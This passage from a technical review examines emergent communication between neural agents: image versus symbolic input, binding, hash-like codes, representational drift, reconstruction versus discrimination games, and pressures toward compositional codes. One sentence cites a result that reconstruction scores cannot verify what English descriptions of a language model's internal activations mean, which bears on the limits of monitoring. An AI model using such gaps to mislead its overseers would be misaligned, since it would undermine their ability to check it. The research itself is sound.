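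Akkerman and colleagues expected graphs to do better and acknowledge that their pictures were perhaps too simple. The pictures showed black shapes in separate cells on a white background, so the agents did not have to separate the shapes from the background or from each other. A shape in a given cell always covered the same pixels, so a small vision network could learn a representation much like a graph. The shapes also did not vary in colour, size or texture, which could have distracted the agents. The result shows that images need not be a handicap when they are this simple, but it is weak evidence about the rendered scenes of 2018, in which the object's location and the floor colour varied.

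### Which shape is where

A compositional code for one object needs only a word for each factor, but a code for two objects also has to show which properties belong together. "Eagle, rabbit, top left, bottom right" fits two different scenes, since either animal could be at the top. Keeping each property attached to the right object is called the binding problem, the subject of *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* (2020). English solves it with word order and small words such as "above". Akkerman and colleagues point out that an emergent language would need a similar device even if it had a perfect word for every shape and position.

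The game gave the agents almost no reason to develop a way to bind shapes to positions. A message without binding is ambiguous only if the distractors include a scene with the same two shapes in swapped positions. For any target, only one of the other 14,699 scenes fits that description. With 19 random distractors, it appears about once in 770 rounds, and the receiver still has an even chance of guessing right. Leaving out the binding would therefore lower accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points.

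Other games with several objects leave the question open for different reasons. Perkins designed scenes in which one textured, coloured square is above or to the right of another, and created negative examples by changing a single attribute. Exchanging the two objects would test binding most directly, but it changes at least two attributes, so none of the negative examples do this. The agents also classified only 67% of the images correctly, where guessing would give 50%, and topographic similarity was 0.08.

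In *Compositional properties of emergent languages in deep learning*, Keresztury and Bruni (2020) used pictures of up to five letters or other characters. The target kept all the spatial relations of the sender's picture, and each of two distractors broke at least one. The agents were right about 90% of the time, but probes could not recover the characters from the messages. Keresztury and Bruni conclude that the messages described low-level features. Naming the characters may also have been of little use, because the distractors were designed to look very much like the target.

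The most encouraging result is from Feng, An and Lu (2024), *Learning Multi-Object Positional Relationships via Emergent Communication*. Their pictures showed two of five shapes in one of four spatial relations, making 100 combinations, of which they held out 20. When sender and receiver saw different pictures of the same combination, accuracy on the held-out combinations was close to 80%, compared with 5% for guessing. A new network could also identify the combination from the message alone 90.8% of the time, which shows that the messages conveyed shapes and relations. But for most of the 20 combinations, the same combination with its shapes swapped was probably not in the test set, so a network could usually identify the right combination without knowing which shape was which.

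Part of the difficulty may be in the vision network. *Lost in the Slots* (2026) examines how current vision-language models bind properties to objects. One popular approach gives each object its own vector, called a slot. The study found that slots lost information about the objects' attributes, and that separate features for each small patch of the image bound properties to objects more reliably, though these also failed at times. Most of the senders described here compress a scene into a single vector before choosing any symbols, so they have to preserve the binding through that step too.

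### What a controlled comparison would need

A direct comparison needs the same scenes, distractors, message limits and training method for both kinds of input, and must score all messages against the same factors. Guo and colleagues, Denamganaï and Walker, and Akkerman and colleagues come much closer to this than the 2018 study did. But each used only one picture for each meaning, which removes much of what makes images difficult, because the agents never have to recognise a rabbit at another size or angle. Feng and colleagues compare such fixed pictures to structured input, and agents trained on fixed pictures failed when the pictures varied.

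If the pictures vary in floor colour and size as well as in colour and shape, an attribute vector that lists only colour and shape gives the symbolic agents a hint about which features matter. Adding floor colour and size to the vector would give them the same information as the agents that see the pictures, and both groups would have to learn which parts are useful.

Agents may do worse with images because the factors are entangled or because a vision network is slow to train on the weak signal from a game, and existing studies do not separate these explanations. A further condition could do so by giving agents attribute vectors scrambled by a fixed nonlinear function, which would entangle the factors without requiring any vision. The function should be nonlinear because a linear mixture would be too easy to undo. Entanglement would be the likely cause if the scrambled vectors led to the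 same codes as images, whereas the same codes as ordinary vectors would point to the slow training of the vision network.

The encoders should also be as similar as possible, and each needs its own untrained baseline. Comparing languages at equal accuracy would be sensible, because the scores reported by Akkerman and colleagues shifted during training. For scenes with two objects, the distractors should regularly include the target with its objects swapped.

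In *Emergent Compositional Communication for Latent World Properties*, Kaszyński (2026) varied the vision network and held almost everything else constant. Senders watched simulated videos and described physical properties such as friction and elasticity, and the receiver judged which of two scenes had more of each. The senders used either DINOv2, a network pretrained on still images, or V-JEPA 2, pretrained on video. For a ball on a ramp, where the differences are visible in single frames, DINOv2 led to higher accuracy on unseen combinations (98.3% against 95.1%). For collisions between identical balls, where only the motion reveals the properties, V-JEPA 2 was better (87.4% against 77.7%), and a larger version of DINOv2 did not close the gap.

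In the ramp experiment, the codes were also almost perfectly compositional in all 80 runs when four senders each watched part of the video. This structure is much stronger than any found in the 2018 pixel games. However, the receiver had a separate output for each property, messages had a fixed number of positions, and the senders' encoders started from a network already trained to compare the properties. Agents can evidently develop a highly compositional code from entangled input when the experimenter gives them this much help.

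## Messages that identify an image without describing it

Suppose that someone shuffles a collection of photographs and deals them evenly into $M$ piles. The sender's message is the number of the target's pile, and the receiver knows which photographs are in each pile. Each distractor then fits the message with probability $1/M$, so the earlier formula for guessing among the candidates that fit gives a success rate of $1 - 1/(2M)$ with two candidates, or 99.5% for 100 messages. The photographs in a pile have nothing in common, so success in the game proves nothing about meaning. Thirteen random piles would give 96%, slightly more than the agents achieved with 13 messages in the two-candidate pixel game of 2018. Adding candidates makes the game harder, but a larger vocabulary makes up for it:

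| Messages | Success with 2 candidates | Success with 128 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 1.6% |
| 13 | 96.2% | 10% |
| 100 | 99.5% | 57% |
| 2,048 | 99.98% | 97% |

Agents cannot memorise the piles for photographs they have never seen, but they can use a rule that works on any picture. For example, a sender could check whether each of ten scattered pixels is brighter than usual, which gives up to 1,024 different messages. Computer scientists call a short code calculated this way a hash. Mihai and Hare point out that hashing is an easy way to win a discrimination game. It works as long as both agents see the same pixels.

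### Agents that communicate about noise

In *How agents see things*, Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018) looked for such codes by rebuilding the two-picture game of Lazaridou and colleagues (2016). As in the original, the agents received photographs as VGG features, and the two pictures always showed different concepts. The sender saw both pictures, with the target first, and chose one of 100 symbols. Of 100 pairs of agents trained from different random starting weights, 96 learned to communicate.

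They then compared how the sender, the receiver and the VGG features represented the same test photographs. For each of the three, they calculated the similarity of every pair of photographs and correlated the resulting lists. A correlation of 1 would mean that the pairs have the same order of similarity in both representations. The correlation was 0.98 between the sender and receiver, but only 0.33 between each of them and the VGG features. In the four pairs of agents that failed to communicate, the sender and receiver agreed less with each other (0.39) but stayed closer to the VGG features (0.58 for the sender and 0.42 for the receiver). As agents learned to communicate, their representations apparently became less similar to the input.

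Photographs of the same concept became less alike in the sender's representation as it drifted. Their average similarity fell from 1.94 to 0.57 on a standardised scale. Two photographs of avocados went from a similarity of 0.82 to −0.27, while a photograph of a cabin in a field and one of a telephone went from 0.02 to 0.94. Losing only the differences between photographs of the same concept would have been harmless, because the agents never had to tell one dog from another, but it should have made those photographs more alike.

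In one test, Bouchacourt and Baroni replaced the photographs' features with lists of random numbers. The table shows how often the agents succeeded, compared with 50% for guessing. In the different-picture game, the two agents see different photographs of the same concepts.

| Agents trained on | Same pictures | Different pictures | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same pictures | 100% | 72% | 95% |
| Different pictures | 98% | 83% | 87% |

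The noise contains no objects, so the code evidently worked without them. But the test does not support Bouchacourt and Baroni's stronger conclusion that the agents had extracted no concept-level information at all. The agents could have compared how furry the two pictures were, using a weighted sum of the VGG features. This sum would also differ between two lists of random numbers, so the agents would succeed on noise even with a code that was partly about fur. In the original 2016 game, symbols did line up with categories to some extent. Lazaridou and colleagues grouped concepts by the symbol that the sender used most often for them. With the same type of sender, features and vocabulary, 41% of concepts belonged to the most common category in their group, 23 percentage points above chance. The drift and the noise test show that the code did not depend on recognising concepts, and that it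 kept little information about what two avocados have in common.

Bouchacourt and Baroni also presented 1,000 pairs of noise vectors twice, with a different member of the pair as the target each time. The sender's preferred symbol changed for more than 99% of the pairs. They take this as a sign that the sender compares the two inputs, as in "the target is the brighter one", rather than describing the target on its own. But a sender that hashed the target alone into one of 100 equally common symbols would also change its symbol for about 99% of the pairs. A better test would keep the target and replace the distractor. If the symbol describes only the target, it should stay the same.

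The 2016 results are better evidence that senders compare the two pictures, because one type of sender needed only two symbols to succeed 99% of the time. If each symbol had depended only on the target, both pictures would often have had the same symbol, and success could not have exceeded about 75%. The sender must therefore have taken the distractor into account. A sender that compares the pictures can get a perfect score with two symbols, using one when the target has the higher value of some feature and the other when it has the lower.

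### Different pictures of the same concept

Lazaridou and colleagues had anticipated part of this problem. In the second version of their game, the sender might see a Chihuahua and the receiver a Boston terrier. A hash of the sender's exact pixels would not identify the receiver's image, so the agents should have to agree on something more general, such as "dog".

They reported a small improvement in how well the symbols matched categories, from 41% to 45% for the sender just described. But the score expected by chance rose more, from 18% to 24%, so the margin over chance shrank slightly. It also shrank in two of the other three configurations that can be compared.

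When Bouchacourt and Baroni repeated this version, only 19 of 100 pairs of agents learned to communicate. In those pairs, the two agents' representations correlated at 0.90 with each other and at only 0.40 (sender) and 0.37 (receiver) with the VGG features. Photographs of the same concept again drifted apart, though less than before (from 1.94 to 1.07). Photographs from the same broad category, such as mammals or furniture, became slightly more alike, which had not happened in the original game. The agents still succeeded on noise 87% of the time.

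The change probably helped only to a limited extent, because two photographs of the same concept share much more than the concept. Pictures of cows tend to be green, and pictures of telephones tend to have plain backgrounds. With a single distractor from another concept, the agents need only a feature that usually differs more between concepts than within them. Even the agents trained on identical pictures scored 72% when tested on different ones, so their code already relied to some extent on such features. This version of the game also requires someone to label the photographs by concept, which brings human categories back into the training.

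### Altered copies of the same picture

Later experimenters altered a single photograph to get different views without needing labels. Mihai and Hare tried several alterations in their game with 127 distractors. The table shows the results for the vision network trained only by the game, whose messages had been the least related to object class. A lower average rank again means that messages conveyed more about the class. The rank would be about 60 if they conveyed nothing about it and about 7 if they conveyed it fully.

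| Change to the game | Receiver picks the target | Target among receiver's top five | Average rank of images from the target's class |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 100% | 57 |
| Noise added to the sender's picture | 94% | 100% | 57 |
| Sender's picture randomly rotated | 92% | 100% | 56 |
| Both noise and rotation | 90% | 100% | 56 |
| Each agent's picture cropped and recoloured separately | 72% | 98% | 42 |
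| Noise and rotation, and sender must also report the rotation | 72% | 98% | 43 |
| Separate cropping and recolouring, and sender must also report the rotation | 53% | 92% | 37 |

Noise had almost no effect, probably because a hash can average over many pixels. Rotation also had little effect. Mihai and Hare suggest that when only the sender's picture is altered, the sender may learn to undo the change. When both pictures were altered independently, neither agent could do this, and the messages became much more informative about class. Cropping and recolouring also change the properties a simple hash would depend on, such as the brightness at a given point.

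Asking the sender to report how its picture had been rotated helped about as much. A network has to recognise something about horses to know which way up a photograph of one should be. The two tasks placed conflicting demands on the vision network, which made training difficult. Pretraining the network without labels, by having it match altered copies of the same picture, reduced this conflict. With noise and rotation, accuracy then rose from 72% to 84%, and the average rank improved from 43 to 40.

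Even the best rank in the table, 37, is less than halfway from 60 to 7. The messages also contained much more than the class. A message that conveyed only "car" would put the target among the receiver's top five choices 36% of the time, compared with 92% for these agents. The additional information might be a description ("yellow, seen from the front") or a more robust hash, and Mihai and Hare say that they could not tell which. Their measure counts only object class, so an agent that described colours perfectly would score much like one that hashed.

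Dessì, Kharitonov and Baroni, in *Interpretable agent communication from scratch*, tested the same idea in 2021 on a much larger scale. They trained both agents, including their vision networks, on 1.3 million photographs from 1,000 categories. The sender had one symbol to send, out of 2,048, and the receiver chose among 128 candidates. In some runs, each agent got its own randomly cropped, recoloured and blurred copy of every photograph. They also varied whether the two agents shared one vision network. They then tested the agents on new photographs from the training categories, on photographs from 80 new categories, and on images made of random pixels:

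| Altered copies in training | Shared vision network | Known categories | New categories | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 91.2% | 90.8% | 43.4% |
| No | Yes | 92.8% | 92.7% | 84.7% |
| Yes | No | 81.5% | 72.0% | 0.8% |
| Yes | Yes | 82.2% | 73.7% | 0.8% |

Agents trained on altered copies did no better than guessing on noise (0.8%), so they could not communicate about it at all. They were also less accurate on photographs, but accuracy is a poor guide here, since sorting the images at random into 2,048 groups would give 97%. Comparing known and new categories is more informative. Agents trained on identical copies did equally well on both, as a hash would, while the other agents lost eight to ten percentage points on new categories, which suggests that their symbols were tied to what the pictures showed.

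Two further results support this. When Dessì and colleagues altered the copies during testing, accuracy fell to between 1 and 2% for agents trained on identical copies, but stayed at about 65% for those trained on altered copies. They also trained linear probes to read the object category from the sender's vision network. The probes were right about 60% of the time for networks trained on altered copies, and less than 5% of the time for networks trained on identical copies. The 60% is nearly as high as the result for SimCLR, a standard method for learning visual features without labels.

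The symbols were only partly interpretable. The most common ones went with pictures such as birds on branches, dogs indoors or things that glow in the dark. Dessì and colleagues measured how much information symbols and category labels shared, on a scale from 0 to 1. For agents with separate vision networks, the score was 0.58 with altered copies and 0.50 without. These scores are not corrected for chance. With 50,000 test photographs and about 2,000 symbols, each symbol covers about 25 photographs, and assigning symbols evenly at random would score about 0.5. The gain from altered copies is real but smaller than 0.58 suggests. A separate score measured how closely related the categories under one symbol are, and it rose from 0.08 to 0.18.

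Dessì and colleagues recognise that passing the noise test is not enough to show that a code is meaningful. They retrained the type of sender that Bouchacourt and Baroni had used, with 127 distractors and identical copies, and it scored 0.8% on noise. They leave the reason open. One possible reason is that they used random pixels, whereas Bouchacourt and Baroni had replaced the features directly. A vision network pretrained on photographs may turn all images of random pixels into nearly the same features, in which case no code, meaningful or not, could tell them apart.

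A more direct way to stop the drift is to penalise it. In *The Curious Case of Representational Alignment*, Kouwenhoven, van Dijk and colleagues (2024) first confirmed that the drift still occurs when the agents receive DINOv2 features. They then added a training penalty that grew as the agents' representations departed from the DINOv2 features or from each other. The penalty stopped the drift and raised topographic similarity, and the agents communicated as well as they did without it. But they did no better on pairs of photographs that differ only in how the same elements are combined, such as a tree that has smashed into a car and a car that has smashed into a tree. Topographic similarity also correlated strongly with how well the two agents' representations matched, so a higher score may partly reflect agreement between the agents rather than messages with meaningful parts.

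### Why reconstruction favours similar images

All these remedies keep the discrimination game. *Semantics and Spatiality of Emergent Communication* (Ben Zion, Carmeli and colleagues, 2024) shows mathematically that this game gives agents no reason to group similar images, but that the reconstruction game does.

When there are fewer messages than images, some images must share a message. Ben Zion and colleagues call a code semantically consistent if two random images with the same message are, on average, closer together than two random images overall. They measure closeness by squared distance. If $X$ is a random image and $S(X)$ its message, the condition is equivalent to

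$$\sum_m P(m)\,\mathrm{Var}[X \mid S(X)=m] < \mathrm{Var}[X].$$

The left side is the average variance among images that share a message. The code is consistent if knowing the message reduces the uncertainty about the image.

In the reconstruction game, the receiver outputs an image, and the error is its squared distance from the target. If several images share a message, the best output is their average, and the expected error for that message is their variance. The average of this error over all messages is the left side of the inequality. An optimal sender minimizes it, so if any available code is semantically consistent, every optimal code must be. The task amounts to $k$-means clustering, a standard method for sorting data into compact groups, with one group per message.

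In the discrimination game, the best receiver rules out every candidate that does not fit the message and guesses among the rest. With two candidates, its success rate is

$$1 - \frac{1}{2}\sum_m P(m)^2.$$

This expression depends on how often the sender uses each message, but not on which images share a message. It is highest when all $M$ messages are equally common, which gives $1 - 1/(2M)$ again. Ben Zion and colleagues prove that equal use is also optimal with more candidates, as long as the distractors are drawn independently. Random piles are therefore among the best possible solutions.

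In one example, the inputs are the 12 numbers from 1 to 6 and from −1 to −6, and there are six messages. One code gives each number the same message as its negative, so 6 and −6 share a message although they are the furthest apart. Another code pairs neighbours, such as 1 with 2 and −1 with −2. With either code, the agents win the two-candidate game 91.7% of the time. In the reconstruction game, the neighbour code has an average squared error of 0.25. The code that pairs opposites has an error of 15.17, the full variance of the inputs, because the average of each pair is 0 and so the receiver's best guess is 0 whatever the message.

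The theorem for discrimination shows only that an optimal code may lack semantic consistency, not that agents will find such a code, and it assumes that the receiver can learn any rule. The choice of distractors also matters. The game rewards messages that each cover a single category if the distractors always come from categories other than the target's. If they always come from the target's own category, it rewards giving different messages to members of that category, and the messages then reveal little about it. In another variant, the receiver sees a different member of the target's category alongside one member of every other category, and optimal messages carry as much information about category as possible. This variant resembles the game with the Chihuahua and the Boston terrier, except that the sender in that game also saw the distractor. Bouchacourt and Baroni's agents, with 83%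 success and 81 failed runs, were far from any optimum.

Ben Zion and colleagues tested the theory on two sets of images. Shapes contains pictures of one object that varies in shape, colour, position, rotation and size, and MNIST contains handwritten digits. Messages had four symbols from a vocabulary of ten, and the discrimination games had 41 candidates. For the reconstruction agents, they counted a success if the target was the candidate closest to the receiver's output. Messages that cover few images automatically have low variance, so the researchers also reassigned the images to messages at random, keeping the number of images per message the same.

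| Images | Training game | Accuracy with 41 candidates | Variance within messages | Variance after random reassignment | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes | Reconstruction | 32% | 1,334 | 2,555 | 48% |
| Shapes | Discrimination | 62% | 2,280 | 2,794 | 18% |
| MNIST | Reconstruction | 88% | 372 | 1,030 | 64% |
| MNIST | Discrimination | 79% | 1,226 | 1,785 | 31% |
| MNIST | Discrimination, distractors show other digits | 87% | 1,382 | 1,822 | 24% |

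Reconstruction produced much more consistent codes on both sets, as predicted, but on Shapes its agents were only half as accurate at picking out the target. Discrimination codes were still more consistent than random ones. The game did not require this, and untrained senders already show the same tendency. The theory also implies that discrimination agents should spread their messages as widely as possible, but they used fewer different messages than the reconstruction agents did (252 against 307 on Shapes).

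### Closeness in pixels and closeness in meaning

The earlier objection that two images can be close in pixels and far apart in meaning also applies here. Consider a version of the eight-pixel images in which the lit square stays on the left and is either bright (9) or dim (5), while the four background pixels are either black (0) or grey (5). Suppose that the sender has only two messages. The reconstruction error is 16 if the messages distinguish the two backgrounds and 25 if they distinguish the bright square from the dim one. The optimal code therefore describes only the background. Both this code and the one that describes the object are semantically consistent by definition.

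Ben Zion and colleagues acknowledge that their results assume that distance reflects meaning, and suggest measuring distance between learned features instead of raw pixels, as they did in their own experiments with features from an autoencoder's encoder. This answers only part of the objection, because training an encoder to rebuild pixels rewards it for preserving whatever covers the most pixels. The comparison may also favour reconstruction, because the reconstruction receiver used the decoder trained together with that encoder.

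The digit labels allow a check that does not depend on distance. Ben Zion and colleagues grouped images by message and calculated how often an image showed its group's most common digit. Reconstruction codes scored almost perfectly, which is impressive for agents that never saw a label, although it helped that each message covered only about two test images. The largest improvement over random reassignment came from the discrimination game in which distractors always showed other digits. The same game's code was the least consistent by the distance measure, with a 24% reduction in variance, as the objection would predict.

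### Consistent messages without parts

Even with a perfect measure of distance, semantic consistency would not show that a code is compositional, because it depends only on which images share a message. Suppose the colour–shape code for boxes and spheres describes many pictures of each object. Replacing its four messages with those of the arbitrary code makes it holistic but leaves the groups of images unchanged. The variance within messages therefore stays the same, as does the reconstruction error of a receiver that has learned the new messages, so neither semantic consistency nor image regeneration can distinguish the two codes. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves a similar result for systems that describe a language model's internal activations in English: no reconstruction score can show what the words mean, because consistent relabelling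 leaves every such score unchanged.

Ben Zion and colleagues therefore propose a stricter property, spatial meaningfulness, which also considers distances between messages. It requires images with identical or nearly identical messages to be closer together, on average, than random images. The researchers prove that reconstruction leads to this property if the receiver is accurate enough and its output changes only gradually as the message changes. Arbitrarily renaming the messages would usually destroy the property. But even if similar images get similar messages, the parts of those messages need not have meanings, as the shared openings for mammals in the 2018 study showed.

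The experiments did not clearly confirm this part of the theory. To test it, the researchers restricted each message to one of five pairs of symbols, so that similar messages formed clusters. On Shapes, the variance within clusters was 4.4% lower than under random reassignment for reconstruction and 2.9% lower for discrimination. On MNIST, discrimination had the larger reduction, at 9.2% compared with 6.8% for reconstruction.

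Standard measures of compositionality also gave different rankings of the two games. On Shapes, topographic similarity was higher for reconstruction (0.34) than for discrimination (0.09). Positional disentanglement was higher for discrimination (0.19 against 0.04), as was bag-of-symbols disentanglement (0.32 against 0.11), though both varied widely between discrimination runs. Topographic similarity was based on distances between the encoder's features, while the other two measures used only colour and shape. Agents that have to redraw the picture must also convey the object's position, size and rotation, which does not raise their scores on those two measures.

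## Pressures that lead agents to name colour and shape separately

In both games, a sender with an arbitrary name for every kind of object can do as well as one with separate words for colour and shape. Agents therefore need some further pressure to develop separate words, and it may come from the choice of pictures, the training method, noise or a change of partners. The 2018 study by Choi and colleagues is still the most detailed account of separate words emerging from pixels.

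### The same-or-different game

The speaker describes one picture, and the listener judges whether another picture shows the same kind of object. The objects come in eight colours and five shapes (box, sphere, cylinder, capsule and ellipsoid), making 40 kinds. Choi and colleagues rendered 100 pictures of each kind, varying the object's position and therefore its apparent size and orientation. Two pictures of a red box are unlikely to match pixel for pixel, so the agents cannot rely on a simple hash of the pixels. A message can have up to 20 symbols from an alphabet of five, "a" to "e". With 13 colours and shapes to describe, the agents cannot give each one its own letter.

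Each agent uses the same networks for speaking and listening. One network processes the picture, another processes the message, and a third combines their outputs into $\hat y$, the agent's confidence, from 0 to 1, that the message fits the picture. The researchers trained the agents with the obverter method from Batali's simulations. At each position in the message, the speaker adds the symbol that gives the highest $\hat y$, and it stops when $\hat y$ exceeds 0.95 or the message reaches 20 symbols.

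The speaker thus picks the symbols that would make it most confident in the intended answer if it were the listener, on the assumption that the other agent will react in the same way. Only the listener learns from the outcome, and the agents regularly swap roles. No gradient has to pass through the choice of symbols, so the method needs neither REINFORCE nor Gumbel-softmax. But both agents must have the same architecture and task, which rules out games where only the listener sees several candidates.

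In early trials with randomly paired objects, the agents described only colour. Suppose the speaker has a red box, and the listener answers "same" whenever its own object is red. The listener is right about the red box and the 35 kinds of object that are not red, and wrong about the other four red shapes. It is therefore right for 36 of the 40 kinds, or 90%, and accuracy in the trials stalled between 90 and 92%. With purely random pairs, a listener that always answered "different" would be right 39 times out of 40, so the early batches probably contained extra matching pairs. Agents in two of the 2018 pixel games also described only colour when that was enough for high accuracy.

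Choi and colleagues then fixed the proportions of the pairs:

| Listener's object compared with the speaker's | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Same colour and same shape | 25% |
| Same shape, different colour | 30% |
| Same colour, different shape | 20% |
| Chosen at random | 25% |

With this mixture, a code that names only colour gives 77.5% accuracy, three percentage points more than always answering "different". Naming the shape as well can therefore add more than 20 points.

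### Three stages of the language

Training lasted 20,000 rounds, and the researchers examined the messages at three points:

| Round | Accuracy | Typical number of messages per kind of object (each agent) | Overlap between the agents' messages | Messages for a red sphere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 66.1% | 1.0 and 1.0 | 0 | a row of "d"s from one agent, a row of "b"s from the other |
| 6,940 | 93.1% | 9.9 and 17.7 | 0 | "aeceaeaaaaeeeeeeee" from one, "aaedacacaaaaaaaaaaaa" from the other |
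| 16,760 | 98.0% | 1.7 and 1.6 | 0.82 | "aac" or "aae" from both |

At first each agent sent the same message for every object. By round 6,940 they communicated well but had no messages in common, so each must have learned to understand the other's language. Choi and colleagues think the many names for each object reflected differences between individual pictures. Most of the improvement in accuracy came before the messages had any visible structure.

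The structure at round 16,760 is easiest to see in a few rows of the full table of messages:

| | Box | Cylinder | Sphere | Capsule | Ellipsoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | aaaac, aaaae | aaac, aaae | aac, aae | ac, ae | c, e |
| Green | aaaaa, aaaaad | aaaa, aaaad | aaa, aaad | aa, aad | a |
| Yellow | aaaaaa | aaaaa | aaaa | aaa | aa, ae |
| Grey | aaa | aa | a | c | b, bd |
| White | bbbbbb | bbbbb, bbbbd | b, d | bbbb, bbbd | bb, bbc, bbd |

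Choi and colleagues divide each message into a prefix for shape and a suffix for colour. For red objects, the prefix has four "a"s for a box, three for a cylinder, two for a sphere, one for a capsule and none for an ellipsoid, and the suffix "c" or "e" means red. The prefixes for green, yellow and grey objects follow the same count of "a"s. The prefixes for blue, white, cyan and magenta objects have "b"s, with five for a box and four for a cylinder.

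Some messages are irregular. Grey has no suffix and instead shortens the prefix by removing "a"s, so the message for a grey box has three "a"s. This rule fails for grey capsules and ellipsoids, whose prefixes have too few "a"s to remove. The message for cyan boxes is a row of 20 "a"s, which does not fit the analysis at all.

Apart from the red row, the code works largely by addition. Green adds one "a" to the number for the shape, yellow adds two, and grey subtracts one. The listener receives only the total, so a message can be ambiguous even when the rule that produces it is regular. For example, "aaa" can mean a grey box, a green sphere or a yellow capsule. Accuracy for these three objects was between 93 and 94.3%, compared with 98% for yellow boxes, which had a unique message.

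Counting also makes the code look worse on standard measures. A red box and a red ellipsoid differ in one factor, but their messages are four edits apart. A grey box and a yellow capsule differ in both factors and have the same message. This may be partly why Bogin, Geva and Berant found such low context independence when they rebuilt the game.

### Five objects held out

In a second experiment, Choi and colleagues trained agents without any blue boxes, red spheres, white cylinders, grey capsules or yellow ellipsoids. The agents still saw every colour and shape in other combinations. The researchers then showed each held-out object to one agent while the other saw each of the 40 kinds of object ten times. Finally, they showed the held-out object to both agents ten times. The last two rows of the table give the accuracy that two simple strategies would achieve in the same test.

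| Held-out object | Speaker sees it | Listener sees it | Both see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue box | 97% | 97% | 100% |
| Red sphere | 92% | 91% | 80% |
| White cylinder | 95% | 95% | 90% |
| Grey capsule | 91% | 91% | 100% |
| Yellow ellipsoid | 91% | 90% | 100% |
| *Strategy: compare colours only* | 90% | 90% | 100% |
| *Strategy: always answer "different"* | 97.5% | 97.5% | 0% |

High accuracy is easy to achieve in the first two columns because 39 of their 40 pairings do not match, so the range of 80 to 100% is less impressive than it sounds. As the researchers point out, the last column shows that the listener did not simply answer "different". However, agents that compared only colours would also have scored 100% in that column, and in the other two they would have done about as well as these agents did on grey capsules and yellow ellipsoids. The results for blue boxes and white cylinders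 are better evidence that the agents conveyed both factors.

The other three objects (red spheres, grey capsules and yellow ellipsoids) may have caused trouble because the agents' usual messages for them all included the single letter "e", which the agents also used for grey spheres. This language again marked shape by the length of the prefix, now mostly with "e"s, and marked some colours by removing letters. Choi and colleagues found a clear pattern in the messages for all the held-out objects except yellow ellipsoids, but a message that follows the pattern can still fail to identify its object.

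The researchers found the prefixes and suffixes by hand, after seeing the messages. Their list for the first language has eight colour rules and eight shape prefixes for 40 objects, plus exceptions. They did not test how well a similarly flexible set of rules would fit an arbitrary code. The red row is too orderly to be a coincidence, but "aaaaaa" could be divided in several ways. They also chose which rounds to analyse, picking round 19,980 for the held-out test because accuracy was high and the agents used few, largely shared messages. Training was unstable in the later rounds, so another round might have given a less tidy language.

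The agents had only two factors to name, and the researchers had chosen the pairs to make both useful. They conclude only that the language "possesses some qualifications to be considered compositional". The experiment shows that agents can find colour and shape in pixels without labels for either. The study did not compare the obverter method with another training method, so we can't tell from it how much the method contributed.

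### Practising colour and shape in separate games

In *Developmentally motivated emergence of compositional communication via template transfer*, Korbak, Kuciński and colleagues (2019) made that comparison and proposed their own method. They used pictures like those of Choi and colleagues, with five colours and five shapes. The sender sent exactly two symbols from a vocabulary of ten, and the receiver had to name both the colour and the shape.

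Template transfer starts with two simpler games, both played by the same receiver. In one, a sender fills the first position of the message, a random symbol fills the second, and the receiver has to name only the colour. In the other, a random symbol fills the first position, a different sender fills the second, and the receiver has to name only the shape. The receiver learns to read colour from the first position and shape from the second, and to ignore the random symbol in each game. It then plays the full game with a new sender. Because the receiver now learns a hundred times more slowly than the sender, the sender has to adapt to the way the receiver already reads messages.

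They held out one shape in each colour and averaged the results over ten runs:

| Training | Both right, training objects | Both right, held-out objects | Average of colour and shape, held-out objects | Topographic similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 4% | 20% | 0.13 |
| Full game only | 99% | 2% | 47% | 0.30 |
| Obverter | 99% | 24% | 51% | 0.55 |
| Template transfer | 100% | 48% | 74% | 0.85 |

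Agents trained only on the full game almost never got both attributes of a held-out object right. The averages imply that they got exactly one right about 90% of the time, as if they had mistaken the object for a familiar one of the same colour or shape. The obverter method improved on this, although its results varied widely between runs.

In a sample code from template transfer, the first symbol stands for colour and the second for shape in 23 of the 25 messages. For example, 4 in first position means cyan and 9 in second position means sphere, so a cyan sphere is "4 9". The symbol 8 means magenta in first position and box in second, so a magenta box is "8 8". The two exceptions are grey ellipsoids, which have the same message as grey spheres, and magenta tori (rings), which have the same message as magenta boxes.

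This is weaker evidence about images than it seems, because Korbak and colleagues trained the vision network to classify colour and shape from labels, then froze it before any game began. The sender therefore received 25 numbers from which a linear classifier could already read both factors. All the training methods used the same network, so the comparison between them is fair. Readable factors were not enough to produce a compositional code, since agents trained only on the full game still developed a mostly irregular one. But template transfer also requires the experimenter to split the task into a colour game and a shape game in advance, so the agents learn to combine two factors that have already been separated.

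### Noise between sender and receiver

Kuciński and colleagues looked for a pressure that works without separate games. Their impossibility theorem implies that compositional codes need biases in both the data and the training, and they examined whether noise could strengthen these biases.

Their second theorem concerns a noisy channel, which replaces each symbol with a different, randomly chosen one with probability $\varepsilon$. Suppose the sender describes a red box as "aa" in the world of four objects, and the receiver decodes whatever arrives. The two codes from the earlier example fail in different ways:

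| Symbols that the noise changes | Colour–shape code | Colour–match code |
|---|---|---|
| First only | "ba", blue box: 1 factor wrong | "ba", blue sphere: 2 factors wrong |
| Second only | "ab", red sphere: 1 factor wrong | "ab", red sphere: 1 factor wrong |
| Both | "bb", blue sphere: 2 factors wrong | "bb", blue box: 1 factor wrong |

The average number of wrong factors is $2\varepsilon$ for the colour–shape code and $3\varepsilon - 2\varepsilon^2$ for the colour–match code. At 10% noise, these are 0.20 and 0.28. The colour–shape code is better when $\varepsilon$ is between 0 and one half, because the noise then changes a single symbol more often than it changes both.

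The theorem generalises this example to $K$ factors. Each factor must have as many values as the alphabet $A$ has symbols, and a message must have $K$ symbols. If $f$ is the object and $f'$ the receiver's interpretation, the loss for a code $\ell$ is

$$J(\ell, f) = \mathbb{E}\big[H(\rho(f', f))\big],$$

where $\rho$ counts the wrong factors and $H$ is any non-negative function that increases with every additional mistake. If $0 < \varepsilon < (|A|-1)/|A|$, then among the codes that give each object its own message, the ones with the lowest loss are exactly the compositional ones.

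The requirement on $H$ gives the agents partial credit for getting one factor right. With all-or-nothing reward, the two codes in the table would do equally well, since both fail whenever the noise changes anything. With partial credit, the code that noise favours depends on which factors the experimenter chooses to score. If the loss counted mistakes about colour and match, noise would favour the colour–match code instead. Noise therefore makes agents use separate symbols for whatever the loss scores separately.

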